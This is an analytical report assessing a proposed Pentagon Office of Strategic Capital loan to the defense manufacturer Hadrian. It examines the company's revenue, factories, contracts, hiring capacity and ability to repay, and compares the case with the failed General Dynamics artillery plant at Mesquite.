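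*Hadrian Raises $260M Series C*, from the venture capital news site Sourcery, reported tenfold annual growth since the company's previous funding round in February 2024. This is almost certainly the same jump from $3 million to about $30 million. A reader trying to fill in the missing years could easily mistake it for a second tenfold jump and put Hadrian's revenue at $300 million, which the company has never claimed.

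The growth is impressive, but it started from almost nothing. Hadrian was only beginning to sell parts in 2023, so an increase of $27 million was enough to multiply its revenue by ten. Growing tenfold again in 2025 would have required an increase of $270 million.

A reviewer should also ask what Hadrian's newer revenue comes from. In 2025 the company began offering to set up and run production inside customers' plants. Depending on the contracts and accounting, payments for equipping a plant could raise revenue before the plant ships any parts.

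### Which factories make parts

Hadrian has just under 3 million square feet across four sites, according to The Robot Report's *Hadrian raises $1.37B to accelerate U.S. defense, aerospace manufacturing* (2026). About three quarters of that space is in Cherokee, Alabama, where Hadrian was still fitting out the plant in September.

| Factory | Opened | Floor area (square feet) | State |
|---|---|---|---|
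| Hawthorne, California | 2023 or earlier | Less than 100,000 | In use in July 2025 |
| Torrance, California | 2024 | 100,000 | Producing |
| Mesa, Arizona | January 2026 | 270,000 to 290,000 | Producing, but output unknown |
| Cherokee, Alabama | Ribbon-cutting in March 2026 | 2.2 million | Still being fitted out in September 2026 |

Hadrian's first factory was in Hawthorne. The 2024 Breaking Defense article says Hadrian outgrew it and moved to Torrance, but the 2025 article counts both as current factories, so Hadrian probably kept some work in Hawthorne.

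The Torrance factory is the best evidence of what Hadrian can do. Power told Breaking Defense that the company launched it in 2024 and took about five quarters to scale up its revenue and output. He did not say how many parts it makes. If the 2024 revenue claim is right, most of that revenue probably came from Torrance.

Mesa is almost three times as large. Hadrian announced it in July 2025 as a $200 million factory. BriefGlance's *Hadrian Fortifies Leadership to Build America's Future Arsenal* reports that it launched in January 2026, close to the date Power had forecast, and is already making aerospace and defense components. That could mean a few machines running on one shift or every machine running through the night. Robotics Press, a site that profiles automation companies, treats Mesa's utilization, the share of its capacity that Hadrian uses, as an open question.

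Saying that Hadrian's Cherokee factory has "opened" can be misleading. The Navy secretary and several members of Congress attended the ribbon-cutting on March 20, 2026, but Breaking Defense's *Navy, Hadrian launch partnership, open facility to build submarine parts* (2026) reported that the factory would start making components only by the end of the year. Almost six months after the ceremony, Everett (2026), in *Hadrian starts hiring at the Shoals submarine plant*, described a first round of hiring that began with managers and engineers. Hadrian was still building out a $360 million production facility on the site, a former railcar factory that had closed in 2021.

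Cherokee is also the first of three facilities that Hadrian plans for naval work. The other two have only been announced, so they are not evidence of production.

So Hadrian has at most three factories making parts, and only Mesa is close to the size of the plants Power wants to build. He told Breaking Defense in 2024 that he wanted "10 to 20 mega factories." The idea of a dozen factories therefore predates the loan talks, which fits the White House official's account that Hadrian brought the proposal to the Pentagon.

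### The Navy and Army contracts

A lender needs three figures for a government contract, though news coverage often gives only one. The ceiling is the most the government could pay. The committed amount is what it has legally set aside for the work so far. The third figure is the value of what the company has delivered, which may be much smaller than the other two.

| | Navy, Cherokee | Army, Red River |
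|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | $900 million | About $80 million, if that total is a ceiling |
| Committed so far | Navy statements describe a $900 million commitment tied to performance, with no amount paid to date | Coverage gives only the total |
| Delivered | First components due by the end of 2026 | Coverage reports no deliveries |

Most of the money in the Navy agreement, often described as a $2.4 billion deal, is private. The U.S. Navy's *Advanced Shipbuilding 'Factory of the Future' Opens in Alabama* (2026) gives the Navy's share as $900 million and the private share as $1.5 billion. A headline about "$2.4 billion in government contracts" therefore overstates the government's share by a factor of more than 2.5.

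In a ceremony speech that the U.S. Navy published, John Phelan, then Navy secretary, said Hadrian's $1.5 billion "comes in first" and the Navy's money follows, "grounded in demonstrated performance." He also said the deal protected the Navy against losses and gave it a share in any success, but he did not explain how. If the contract matches this description, the Navy does not have to take Hadrian's track record on trust, because it can hold back money until the factory performs. OSC could write a loan the same way.

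The $1.5 billion is a large promise for a company of Hadrian's size. By the announcement, Hadrian had raised a little over $700 million from investors in total, according to Robotics Press, or about half of what it was supposed to put in. It may have arranged loans or found other private backers. The August funding round brought its total to about $2 billion, which would cover the promise, but Cherokee could then take three quarters of all the money Hadrian has ever raised, leaving little for its share of a dozen more factories.

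The Navy expects the project to take 18 to 24 months to reach full-rate production. If that period began with the ceremony, it ends between September 2027 and March 2028. Before then, Hadrian has to set up the automated lines, prove that each component meets its specification, satisfy the Navy's submarine safety program, and produce in small quantities. A few parts by the end of this year would come from these early steps. They would show that Hadrian can make a submarine component, but not that it can make thousands of them on schedule.

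Hadrian may already have made some naval parts elsewhere. Power said in July 2025 that the company was doing its maritime manufacturing in California, but he did not say what parts it had made or how many. Those parts would be useful evidence, particularly if a shipyard has inspected and installed them.

Less is clear about the Army award. Robotics Press, citing Defense Daily, reports an $80 million contract at Red River, an Army depot in Texas, announced on March 18, two days before the Cherokee ceremony. The site argues that the two contracts close a gap in the evidence about Hadrian's government customers. They show that both the Navy and the Army were willing to choose the company, but both were less than nine months old when ProPublica reported the loan talks, too recent to provide much evidence about delivery.

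The Navy and Army also belong to the same department as OSC, so a reviewer who counts their contracts as outside endorsements of Hadrian would partly be relying on the Pentagon's own earlier decisions. Delivery records from those contracts would be much stronger evidence, and OSC should be able to get them from colleagues.

### The case for Hadrian

The best evidence in Hadrian's favor is that demanding customers seem to keep ordering, if Power's account is right. A faulty part can delay a rocket or ground an aircraft, so aerospace companies are usually slow to trust a new supplier. Power told Breaking Defense that once customers try Hadrian "once or twice," they start awarding it large production contracts very quickly. He said 80% of Hadrian's revenue in 2024 came from production contracts lasting three to seven years.

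Power gave another reason for their willingness. Many small suppliers are struggling, and he said he got a call almost every day from a large defense contractor that was about to lose one. A buyer in that position may accept a supplier it would otherwise have tested for longer. Long contracts make it less likely that Hadrian is only a stopgap, but its customers may still have had few alternatives.

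Hadrian also outgrew the small-shop category very quickly. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, estimates that roughly 90% of American machine shops have less than $7 million in revenue. If Hadrian reached about $30 million in 2024, it passed $7 million in its second year of selling parts. About half of its business then was defense work, so it also had customers outside the military, which matters for a loan limited to dual-use technology.

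Evertiq's *Hadrian raises $1.4 billion to build automated factories in US* (2026) lists five firms that jointly led the August funding round, including Baillie Gifford and Valor Equity Partners, with JPMorganChase's Strategic Investment Group alongside them. Investors of this size normally examine a company's accounts before they buy, so they probably saw the revenue and delivery figures that outsiders lack. RTX's venture arm also invested in 2024, and RTX has engineers who could judge the quality of Hadrian's parts.

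Investors' confidence in Hadrian should not replace OSC's own review. Investors who buy shares can accept a high chance of failure in return for a small chance of an enormous gain, which a plain loan does not offer. Their confidence may also depend on the Pentagon's. Robotics Press puts Hadrian's valuation at $1.6 billion in January 2026, and by August it had risen almost fivefold, with the Navy and Army awards in between. If investors paid more because the military had chosen Hadrian, their investment is not independent evidence that the Pentagon chose well.

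### From good parts to high volume

Repeat orders and rising revenue are good evidence that Hadrian can make parts customers want, but weaker evidence that it can make them in large volumes. A supplier could satisfy a customer with 50 brackets a month and still fail at 5,000. Problems that a skilled engineer can fix by hand in a small batch become expensive when they recur all day. Tools wear out, metal varies from one delivery to the next, and inspection can fall behind cutting. A long contract shows that a customer expects Hadrian to handle these problems, but only its deliveries can show whether it does.

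Hadrian would also be making different products. It built its business on precision machining, but naval products often need particular welding or inspection techniques, as Breaking Defense noted when Hadrian set up its maritime division in 2025. The company was also only beginning to expand into munitions and drones then. A reviewer could learn little about Hadrian's welding from its years of accurate cutting in Torrance, and less about whether it could assemble a finished weapon.

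Mesa is the most useful place to look for better evidence because it is much bigger than Torrance, has been open for most of a year, and, unlike Cherokee, already makes parts. A reviewer could ask for monthly figures on how many parts were ordered, shipped, rejected by Hadrian or the customer, and delivered late. If output rose steadily while rejections and delays fell, Hadrian would have a strong answer to the charge that it is untested. Hadrian should be able to provide these figures quickly, since it says its own software already handles scheduling and inspection.

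## Checking whether Hadrian could build and staff a dozen factories

Hadrian's own dates and hiring figures support the Pentagon staff's doubt that it could expand and hire quickly enough. The company started making parts at its Mesa factory about as quickly as it had promised. But it takes far longer to fully staff a factory, and it has never brought several large factories into production at the same time.

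### From an empty site to full output

A new factory goes through roughly seven steps, each with its own usual causes of delay.

| Step | What usually delays it |
|---|---|
| Site and power | Permits, repairs to old buildings, a wait for transformers or a bigger grid connection |
| Machine tools | Backlogs at the machine makers, then installation and calibration |
| Software set-up | Machines or processes that are new to the software |
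| Security clearances | Government background checks, which the company cannot speed up |
| Hiring and training | Too few experienced people within driving distance |
| Customer approval of parts | Samples that fail, or a queue for the customer's inspectors |
| Full production | Breakdowns, scrap and late materials that appear only at high volume |

Hadrian can work on several of these steps at once. It can order machines while electricians rewire the building, and hire people while the machines are on their way. Customer approval has to come late, because the customer usually wants samples from the machines that will make the real parts. So a company can finish the first five steps quickly and still wait months for approval, the sixth.

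Cherokee shows the benefits and limits of a good site. The old railcar plant gave Hadrian 2.2 million square feet under one roof, and 256 Today's *Inside Hadrian’s $2.4 billion Factory 4* reports that competitively priced power and access to the Tennessee River helped attract the company. But the river is most useful with a port, and in March local officials were still trying to get one built. Franklin County Times' *Hadrian plant is ‘game changer’ for Alabama* (2026) calls the port much needed for Hadrian's operation. Power equipment can also be a problem. Knowles (2026), in *Virginia Transformer stacks Alabama’s role in America’s energy buildout*, describes a transformer plant in nearby Muscle Shoals as part of a national infrastructure bottleneck. Hadrian would need a dozen sites and would presumably use the easiest ones first.

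Anyone who works with classified designs needs a security clearance, though most machinists don't need one. Export rules also limit most work on military drawings to US citizens and permanent residents, which shrinks the pool of recruits.

Customer approval depends partly on certificates. Robotics Press points out that established competitors already hold AS9100, a quality standard for aerospace suppliers, and Nadcap, an accreditation for special processes such as welding and heat treatment. Hadrian has not publicly disclosed its certification status at production scale. It may hold the certificates without having published them, and OSC could find out by asking the company.

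### Six months to the first parts

Hadrian (2025) wrote in its July 2025 funding announcement that its factories "are built to go online in under six months." The best evidence for this is its Mesa factory, which it announced on July 17, 2025, and promised would be fully operational by January. When Hadrian held the ribbon cutting on January 29, 2026, the factory was "already in production," according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *Hadrian Celebrates Ribbon Cutting Of Factory 3 Facility In Mesa* (2026). A little over six months is very fast, although Hadrian may have started work before the announcement.

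"Fully operational" was an exaggeration, though. The same release describes Mesa's 350 jobs as still to come in early 2026. Robotics Press reports that Hadrian had 382 employees in February 2026. If Mesa had already filled those jobs, Hadrian would have had only 32 people for its California factories and everything else.

Power told Breaking Defense that Torrance took about five quarters to scale up, which gives a rough idea of how long the other factories will take. At that pace, Mesa would reach full output around April 2027.

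| | Mesa | Cherokee |
|---|---|---|
| Ribbon-cutting | January 29, 2026 | March 20, 2026 |
| First parts, as announced | January 2026 | Within a year of the ribbon-cutting |
| First parts, actual | In production by the ribbon-cutting | Still fitting out the plant in September |
| Full output, as announced | January 2026 | 18 to 24 months after the start |
| Full output, actual | No public figures | Not yet due |
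| Planned workforce | 350, in early 2026 | More than 100 by the end of 2026, 900 by the end of 2029 |

Hadrian did not get Cherokee online in six months, at least counting from the ribbon-cutting. Defense Daily's *Hadrian Launches AI-Powered Maritime Industrial Base Factory, Starts with Sub Focus* reported in March that the plant was to produce submarine parts within a year, a slightly later deadline than the end of 2026, which Breaking Defense reported. Cherokee is harder to bring online than Mesa because it is far larger and its parts have to satisfy the Navy's submarine safety program. But any of the dozen factories that made submarine components or munitions would also be hard to bring online.

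Cherokee's dates are also hard to reconcile. The Navy's estimate implies full-rate production by March 2028, while under the hiring goal Everett reports, the plant would not be fully staffed until 21 months later. MarineLink applies the 24-month target only to the first phase, which might explain the gap. But the head of the local development authority has said the plant could pass 1,000 jobs before that phase is finished. Perhaps Hadrian can reach full rate on its first few components with part of the workforce. OSC should ask how many parts a month count as "full rate."

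In July 2025 Hadrian also promised to "announce and scale four to five additional facilities" over the next year and to have a 400,000-square-foot headquarters running by January 2026. By August 2026, The Robot Report counted four Hadrian sites. Cherokee was the only large factory the company had added since Mesa, though it had announced several others, including one in Texarkana for the Army. The headquarters probably didn't open on time at its planned size. In January Hadrian's two sites outside Mesa covered only about 310,000 square feet combined, though that count may have left out offices. Hadrian met its date for opening the Mesa factory but fell well behind on expanding in several places at once, which is more relevant to the proposed loan because building a dozen factories would require it.

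The drone maker Anduril is a useful comparison. It announced its Arsenal-1 factory in Ohio early in 2025 and aimed to start production in July 2026. Axios' *Massive Anduril weapons plant preps for production* (2026) reported that in March the factory was days from starting, about four months early. This shows that a young defense company can open a large factory quickly. But Anduril expected to have only 250 people there by the end of 2026 and to hire 4,000 over the next decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril's New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins*. Anduril does not expect its next plant, a Maryland shipyard that will make submarine components, to begin operations until 2030, according to MarineLink's *US Navy, Anduril Unveil $6.6B Shipyard Plan for Submarine Parts Production* (2026). That site needs new buildings and a dock more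 than a thousand feet long. Six months is a reasonable target for installing standard machines in a finished building, but too short to assume for a whole program.

### What a newcomer can learn in 30 days

Hadrian says it needs 30 to 60 days to train people with no manufacturing experience, such as former nurses, shop workers and marines, and that some then run ten machines at a time. John Phelan, then Navy secretary, repeated the 30-day figure in a speech at Cherokee, but the plant there had not started hiring, so his speech is not further evidence for the figure.

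The claim is believable for some jobs. Suppose a machine takes 55 minutes to cut a part, and a worker needs five minutes to unload it and load the next block of metal. One worker can then keep twelve machines busy. If the cut takes only 15 minutes, the worker can keep up with only four. Running ten machines therefore depends partly on long cuts, and it assumes that nothing goes wrong.

When something goes wrong, it takes experience to work out whether the tool is worn, the block has moved or the metal is slightly out of specification. Programming difficult parts, repairing robots and welding for submarines also take experience. Hadrian's software may reduce the number of experienced people a factory needs, but the first openings at Cherokee were for upper management and engineers, who can't be trained in a month. If one worker in ten needs years of experience, a dozen factories the size of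 Mesa would need 420 such people, more than Hadrian's entire staff in February.

Location makes this harder because Cherokee has only about 1,000 residents, and the plant would eventually employ nearly that many people. Many residents already drive to Decatur or Huntsville for work, and an average wage of about $35 an hour should persuade some of them to stay. Alabama's community colleges and industrial training agency will help teach recruits, but good training programs may not be enough. Eastern Connecticut, where the Navy's submarine work has also grown, has an unusually coordinated system for moving people into manufacturing. Even so, the volume of work is straining the region's suppliers, schools and infrastructure, according to Area Development's *Connecticut's submarine boom tests its workforce pipeline* (2026).

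*Hadrian partners with Alabama, Auburn on 3-year Iron Bowl initiative* (Blevins, 2026) describes Hadrian's agreement with Alabama's two big universities, which starts in 2027 and covers factory visits, mentoring, help with engineering courses and sports sponsorship. The agreement could help Hadrian find engineers by the end of the decade, but it will do little to staff a factory that opens next year.

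OSC could test the training claim most simply by tracking everyone Hadrian hired at Mesa in a single month. It could ask how many were working without supervision after 60 days, how many machines each ran, how much scrap they produced and how many had quit.

### How many people a dozen factories would need

Hadrian had 700 employees in August 2026, according to Manufacturing Dive, which is the latest reliable headcount. If the February figure of 382 is right, the company added about 53 people a month between those dates. To reach its goal of 2,000 on time, it has to add 108 a month, about twice as many.

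Hiring on that scale is difficult but possible. *Defense tech startup Anduril has hired more than 1,000 employees* (Mathews, 2024) reported that Anduril hired that many people in nine months, or about 111 a month. That figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't show that Anduril could have staffed factories at the same speed.

Twelve factories with 350 workers each would need 4,200 people, six times Hadrian's August headcount. The total depends heavily on plant size and the amount of automation. For comparison, Evertiq's *BAE Systems to expand manufacturing capabilities in Colorado* (2026) reports that BAE expects to hire more than 200 people at its new Colorado factory over 12 to 24 months and could have about 600 there at full capacity.

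| Type of factory | Workers in each | Workers in twelve | Years to hire them at 1,300 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesa with half the staff, through more automation | 175 | 2,100 | 1.6 |
| Mesa as planned | 350 | 4,200 | 3.2 |
| BAE's Colorado plant | 600 | 7,200 | 5.5 |
| Cherokee | 900 | 10,800 | 8.3 |

The last column assumes that Hadrian keeps up a hiring pace it has promised for the coming year but not yet achieved, and that every new hire goes to the dozen factories. It also leaves out people who quit. If 15% of a workforce of 4,900 quit each year, Hadrian would have to hire 735 people a year to stay the same size.

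The reported $15 billion suggests that the factories would be bigger than Mesa. Divided among a dozen factories, it is $1.25 billion each, more than six times what Mesa cost and about half the total investment in Cherokee. If the factories are that big, 4,200 workers is probably too low an estimate. But the loan might be for far less than $15 billion, which would make smaller factories more likely.

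More automation would reduce the total, but by less than it seems. 256 Today puts Hadrian's machine uptime at 75% to 80%, compared with roughly 30% in traditional aerospace manufacturing. At that rate, a factory can make the same number of parts with fewer than half the machines, and needs fewer people to load them. But it still needs engineers and repair technicians, who are the hardest to find. The uptime figure comes from Hadrian itself, and implies its machines run about two and a half times as long as usual, less than the fourfold advantage the company has claimed elsewhere.

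Hadrian could plausibly staff twelve Mesa-sized factories in four or five years if it opened them in stages. To do it in two years, it would have to hire 175 people a month, more than three times its recent pace and well above Anduril's. The published accounts don't include Hadrian's proposed schedule, so outsiders can't tell which timeline it is closer to.

### The General Dynamics shell factory

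A factory with plenty of workers can also fail. The Army paid General Dynamics $533 million for an artillery plant in Mesquite, near Dallas, that never produced a usable shell, according to a July 2026 report by the Defense Department's inspector general. ProPublica reconstructed the failure from internal documents, photographs, videos and interviews with 36 current and former employees of the company and the government.

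After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Army urgently needed more 155 mm shells, the standard American artillery round. General Dynamics was the only US company that made their metal bodies, mostly at a century-old plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania. Firat Gezen, who ran its ordnance business, proposed using a production line from Repkon instead of copying Scranton's methods. Repkon was a Turkish company that had never had a Pentagon contract. Its machines spin the steel and roll it into shape, a process called flow-forming. Gezen told officials that the same equipment could make shells of several sizes and that Repkon had a line available immediately.

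Repkon had designed that line for an older shell made from a different steel, and had never used it to make the newer model. It would not let the Army or General Dynamics inspect the lines that other countries were running, citing its customers' privacy. The Army still made the first of a series of awards worth almost $600 million in November 2022. It considered no competing proposals and let work begin before the two sides had settled the final terms. It also ordered three lines, although Gezen had proposed only one and nobody had shown that the equipment could make a shell to the Army's specifications.

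Officials and executives celebrated the opening on May 29, 2024. Three former workers said the shells on display came from elsewhere, and one worker picked up a shell that seemed to be plastic. The company had already missed a scheduled first article test, in which a factory makes sample parts to prove it can meet the specification.

Former workers described robot arms that caught fire and smashed into other machines, presses they had to hit with sledgehammers, and flow-forming equipment that cracked the steel. Repkon refused to share passwords for important machines, which people in Turkey sometimes operated remotely. The buildings had cracked walls and flooded when it rained. So few shells passed inspection that many workers had nothing to do, and managers restricted their phones and later banned their crossword books.

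In July 2024, the chief executive of General Dynamics told investors that the first line was "running and producing as we anticipated," but six former workers said the line was not making any usable shells. The company had missed eight deadlines by the time the Army stopped work on two of the three lines in August 2025.

A General Dynamics spokesperson said ProPublica's reporting "fundamentally mischaracterizes the circumstances" and unfairly attacks the company's honesty and safety record, but did not answer a request to specify the errors. The company has also said that it "met or exceeded requirements," according to the inspector general. Gezen, who has since retired, told ProPublica that neither the company nor the Army did anything wrong. The Army says it will recover money through discounts on future orders.

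General Dynamics is now replacing most of the Repkon machines with traditional ones and investing $200 million of its own money. It has also brought in Deterrence, a three-year-old AI company that has never had a Pentagon contract. It told investors that it expects to be in production next year.

The easiest mistake for Hadrian and the Pentagon to repeat is ordering many factories before one has worked. The Army bought three copies of an unproven line. The proposed loan would pay for a dozen factories, although Hadrian has published no output figures for Mesa and was still fitting out Cherokee in September. The US military is again short of munitions, so the pressure to hurry is similar.

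Whether Hadrian would be relying on an unproven process depends on what the factories make. Hadrian already sells machined parts to demanding customers, so in machining it has passed the point at which Mesquite failed. Finished munitions would be new to the company, as would casting and forging, which it plans to do at one of its future Navy plants. The Army could have avoided much of its loss by requiring good sample shells before it ordered the second and third lines. OSC could similarly refuse to pay for a second munitions factory until a customer had approved parts from the first.

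Hadrian is much less likely to lose control of its machines. It writes the software and runs the factories itself, so it would not depend on a secretive supplier for the passwords to a whole production line. It also chose standard equipment that other companies use every day, so if a machine breaks, it can find someone else to fix it.

Mesquite's idle workers are also a reason for caution about the staff concerns, since a lender who checked only whether General Dynamics could hire enough people might have approved the project. Hiring quickly would have made the failure more expensive, because the company would have been paying more people to wait.

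### Whether partners would help

If established manufacturers in a consortium staffed eight of the twelve factories, Hadrian would need about 1,400 people for the other four, assuming each employed as many people as the Mesa plant. The manufacturers might also bring security clearances and customers who already trust their parts.

The twelve factories would still need the same number of workers. The American defense manufacturing workforce has fallen from roughly 3 million in the mid-1980s to about 1.1 million, according to 256 Today, so Hadrian and its partners would be looking for many of the same experienced people. A partner could staff a new factory quickly by moving machinists from an old one, but the old one would then make fewer parts.

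Partners would also have to agree on how to run the factories, and Hadrian's software depends on a standard set of machines. Phelan praised the company for "a single system doing what used to require dozens of suppliers." If the partners adopted that system, Hadrian's engineers would have to help set up all twelve factories and could become the new bottleneck. The partners could instead keep their own machines and methods, which would make the work easier to divide, but then Hadrian's claims about six-month openings and 30-day training would not apply to their factories.

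Experience alone would not solve this problem. General Dynamics had made shells for years and still failed at Mesquite, partly because it depended on another company for the machines. A consortium would work better if one company were clearly responsible for each factory, from constructing the building to producing approved parts, and had to pay for its own delays.

Hadrian already works with Lockheed Martin on a small scale, operating a production cell inside one of its missile plants. Under an agreement for Lockheed's site in Grand Prairie, Texas, Hadrian is supposed to speed up production of parts for Patriot and THAAD interceptors. OSC could ask Lockheed how long the cell took to set up, which company's employees run it, and how soon its parts passed inspection.

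## Checking whether Hadrian could repay

Even if Hadrian built and staffed its factories on time, it would have to sell enough parts to pay for them. Its known sales are far too small to repay a loan close to the reported $15 billion. Repayment would have to come from sales by factories that don't exist yet, probably mostly to the Pentagon. OSC may also lack the budget for a loan this large.

### Why the valuation is a weak guide

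A $15 billion loan would be about 1.9 times the $7.87 billion valuation from Hadrian's August 2026 funding round. Erfan writes that the Pentagon's documents about the loan cite this round.

A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. If the $7.87 billion includes the new money, as is usual, investors paid $1.37 billion for about 17% of the company. The other $6.5 billion is the value of the remaining shares at the same price, and Hadrian can't use it to pay a lender. Hadrian could sell more shares, but a company struggling with its debts usually gets a much lower price.

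The loan could also raise Hadrian's valuation. According to a June 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), OSC's much smaller loan of $620 million to the startup Vulcan Elements was twice the company's valuation, and estimates of that valuation then grew tenfold. A lender that took the higher valuation as evidence that Vulcan could repay would partly be relying on the effect of its own loan.

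A better guide is cash flow, the money a company has left each year after paying its workers, suppliers and other running costs. Collateral matters if the cash runs out, but a dozen factories could sell for much less than Hadrian owed on them. OSC's funding notice in the Federal Register (2024) describes its loans as senior, meaning OSC gets paid before other lenders, and also allows some loans with no collateral.

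### About $1.2 billion a year

Neither side has published any terms, so the figures below are assumptions. Suppose Hadrian borrows at 5% interest and repays in equal yearly payments over 20 years. The standard formula is:

payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. At 5% over 20 years, Hadrian would pay about eight cents a year for each dollar borrowed. The table also shows a $5 billion loan because the Pentagon disputes the $15 billion figure.

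| | $15 billion loan | $5 billion loan |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | $1.20 billion | $0.40 billion |
| Payment compared with estimated 2024 revenue of $30 million | 40 times | 13 times |
| Payment compared with the Navy and Army contract ceilings, about $980 million together | 123% | 41% |
| Yearly payment if Hadrian pays nothing for the first three years | $1.54 billion | $0.51 billion |
| Yearly sales needed if 15% of sales can go to the loan | $8.0 billion | $2.7 billion |

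Hadrian's revenue has probably grown since 2024. The two contracts would pay out over several years, and Hadrian would spend most of the money making the parts. Even if it had no costs, the contracts would not cover one year's payment on the larger loan.

The August round would cover about 14 months of those payments. But Power said the money would pay for "massive investments" in the workforce and the Opus software, according to samsearch, a contracting software company that summarized a CNBC report.

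OSC offers to defer payments for several years and to match the schedule to a company's expected income, according to Office of Strategic Capital's *OSC Credit Program*, a web page for borrowers. Hadrian would need this because its factories would earn nothing during construction. But interest normally keeps adding up during the delay, so the later payments in the table are higher. Hadrian would owe less interest if OSC paid out the loan in stages.

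The interest rate could also differ from 5%. OSC starts with the Treasury's borrowing rate for a similar period and adds a risk premium. Each extra percentage point would cost Hadrian about $104 million a year on a $15 billion loan.

The last row of the table is the most demanding. To sell $8 billion of parts a year, each of a dozen factories would have to sell about $670 million. That is $1.9 million per worker if each factory has 350 workers, as planned for Mesa, or about $740,000 if each has 900, as planned for Cherokee. By comparison, a small machine shop with 20 employees and $7 million in revenue sells $350,000 per worker.

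Those numbers are possible if Hadrian needs only a tenth of the usual labor, as it says. A lender would therefore be betting on both the automation and the orders. If Hadrian shared the debt with four other companies and borrowed only $3 billion, its payment would fall to about $240 million a year, still eight times its estimated 2024 revenue.

### Hadrian compared with other borrowers

Dewey lists the amounts of OSC's main announced deals, several of which are still conditional commitments. The table adds two large commitments by the Department of Energy, which has lent to companies for much longer than OSC.

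| Borrower | Amount | Terms or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfspeed, semiconductor components | $1.5 billion | Conditional |
| Performance Drone Works, drones | $820 million | Conditional, for high-volume production of drone components |
| Vulcan Elements, rare-earth magnets | $620 million | Pentagon also gets rights to buy shares |
| Phoenix Tailings, rare earths | $500 million | Dewey gives only the amount |
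| Neros, drones | $450 million | Conditional |
| MP Materials, rare earths | $150 million | Dewey gives only the amount |
| BlueOval SK, car batteries (Energy Department, 2024) | $9.63 billion | For battery plants owned by Ford and SK On |
| PG&E, electricity and gas (Energy Department, 2025) | Up to $15 billion | Loan guarantee for power projects |

The six OSC deals total about $4 billion. The reported loan to Hadrian would be almost four times that amount, and even a $5 billion loan would exceed it.

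PG&E's case shows that the government can lend $15 billion to one company. But PG&E is a California utility with more than $20 billion in yearly revenue and millions of customers who can't easily switch providers. BlueOval SK was new, like many of OSC's borrowers, but it was backed by two large manufacturers. Hadrian's partners might provide similar backing if they guaranteed the debt. According to its page for borrowers, OSC requires a guarantee from a creditworthy sponsor when a company is at an early stage or has too little operating history. The 2024 notice set the minimum history at three years, which Hadrian now meets.

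According to IBTimes UK, the Vulcan deal was to give the Pentagon warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. Warrants would also be useful in the Hadrian loan because they let taxpayers share the gain if the company does very well, though they don't help a struggling company make its payments.

OSC has little experience collecting debts. The office lent nothing before 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Political Wire (2026), and has since hired bankers and consultants to help it lend more than $200 billion. In late May, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Investment Office Would Expand Reach With Funding Boost* (2026) put its total direct and conditional financing at only $1.25 billion. Its oldest loans are too recent to show how often its borrowers fail to repay.

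### Repaying the Pentagon with Pentagon money

The former defense officials who spoke to Faturechi and Davis worried that Hadrian would repay the loan with money from Pentagon contracts.

This is not always a problem. Suppose the Pentagon needs missile cases and other suppliers charge $1,000 each. If Hadrian sells it equally good cases for $1,000 and repays the loan from its profit, the repayment is real, because the Pentagon would have spent that money anyway. If the Pentagon pays Hadrian $1,200 to keep the company in business, the extra $200 is a subsidy. The accounts would show the loan being repaid, but taxpayers would be covering part of each payment through the higher price. Taxpayers would also be covering part of the repayment if the Pentagon bought cases it didn't need.

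Banks also lend to defense companies that depend on government contracts, but unlike a bank, the Pentagon can place orders with a borrower to help it repay its loan.

OSC has had a rule against this kind of dependence. In its 2024 notice, it asked whether the government would be the only user of the product, and whether repayment would depend mostly on current or expected federal money. Either one makes a project ineligible, according to OSC's page for borrowers. Office of Strategic Capital's *Equipment Finance* (2024), a fact sheet for the same program, is even stricter and calls for repayment from a "non-governmental source." These terms come from a program for loans of $10 million to $150 million, and OSC may not apply them to Hadrian.

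If it did, at least half of the repayment would have to come from other customers. On the assumptions above, that means about $4 billion a year in civilian sales. About half of Hadrian's business was defense work in 2024, so it might have met this test when it was small. Factories for munitions and submarine parts would make the test much harder to meet. OSC would also have to decide how to count sales to a company like Lockheed Martin, which is private but gets much of its money from the Pentagon.

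The rule is partly meant to keep budgeting honest. Congress told the Pentagon and the White House budget office to write criteria that limit the government's part in a project, so that it is appropriate to budget the project as a loan. An agency has to budget the full price of a factory it buys, but only the expected loss on a loan it makes. If the Pentagon financed a factory, bought everything it made and supplied all the money for repayment, it would in effect be buying the factory in installments while recording a fraction of the cost.

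### The case for lending anyway

Private finance might be too expensive for Hadrian to build the factories. If Hadrian raised $15 billion by selling shares at the August price, the new investors would own about two thirds of the company. If a private lender charged 12%, the yearly payment would be about $2 billion instead of $1.2 billion. Hadrian would have to add the difference to the price of its parts or give up the plan. The Pentagon would buy many of those parts, so it might save money by providing the cheaper loan.

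The Pentagon argues in its budget request, the Department of War's *Defense Strategic Capital Credit Program* (2026), that private debt is often insufficient or unavailable in these industries and that American companies struggle against rivals backed by adversary governments. The military also has a serious need for more production. Defense Daily reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the United States has probably used up at least half of its missile interceptors since June 2025. New factories could be worth a lot to the military even if the government lost some money on the loan. *Government Lending 2.0*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says of government loans generally that their official cost measures expected credit losses and leaves out benefits such as more reliable supplies.

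However, a private lender would charge 12% because it might not get its money back, and the government would take the same risk at a lower interest rate.

Instead of lending Hadrian the money, the Pentagon could promise to buy a certain number of parts at a fixed price, and Hadrian could use that promise to borrow privately. Private lenders would then lose money if the factories opened late. The Navy's deal at Cherokee is closer to this, since $1.5 billion of private money is supposed to go in first. If private lenders refused to finance the dozen factories even with firm orders, OSC would have reason to doubt the plan.

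### How a $15 billion loan becomes a $1.5 billion cost

When a federal agency makes a loan, Congress needs to provide only the credit subsidy, which is the loan's expected lifetime cost to the government in today's money. The loan account borrows the rest from the Treasury and repays it as the borrower repays the loan.

If Hadrian had a one-in-five chance of defaulting, and the government would lose half its money in a default, the expected loss would be 10% of the loan, leaving out fees and extra interest. A $15 billion loan would then need a credit subsidy of $1.5 billion, and the account would borrow the other $13.5 billion. A $5 billion loan would need a $500 million subsidy.

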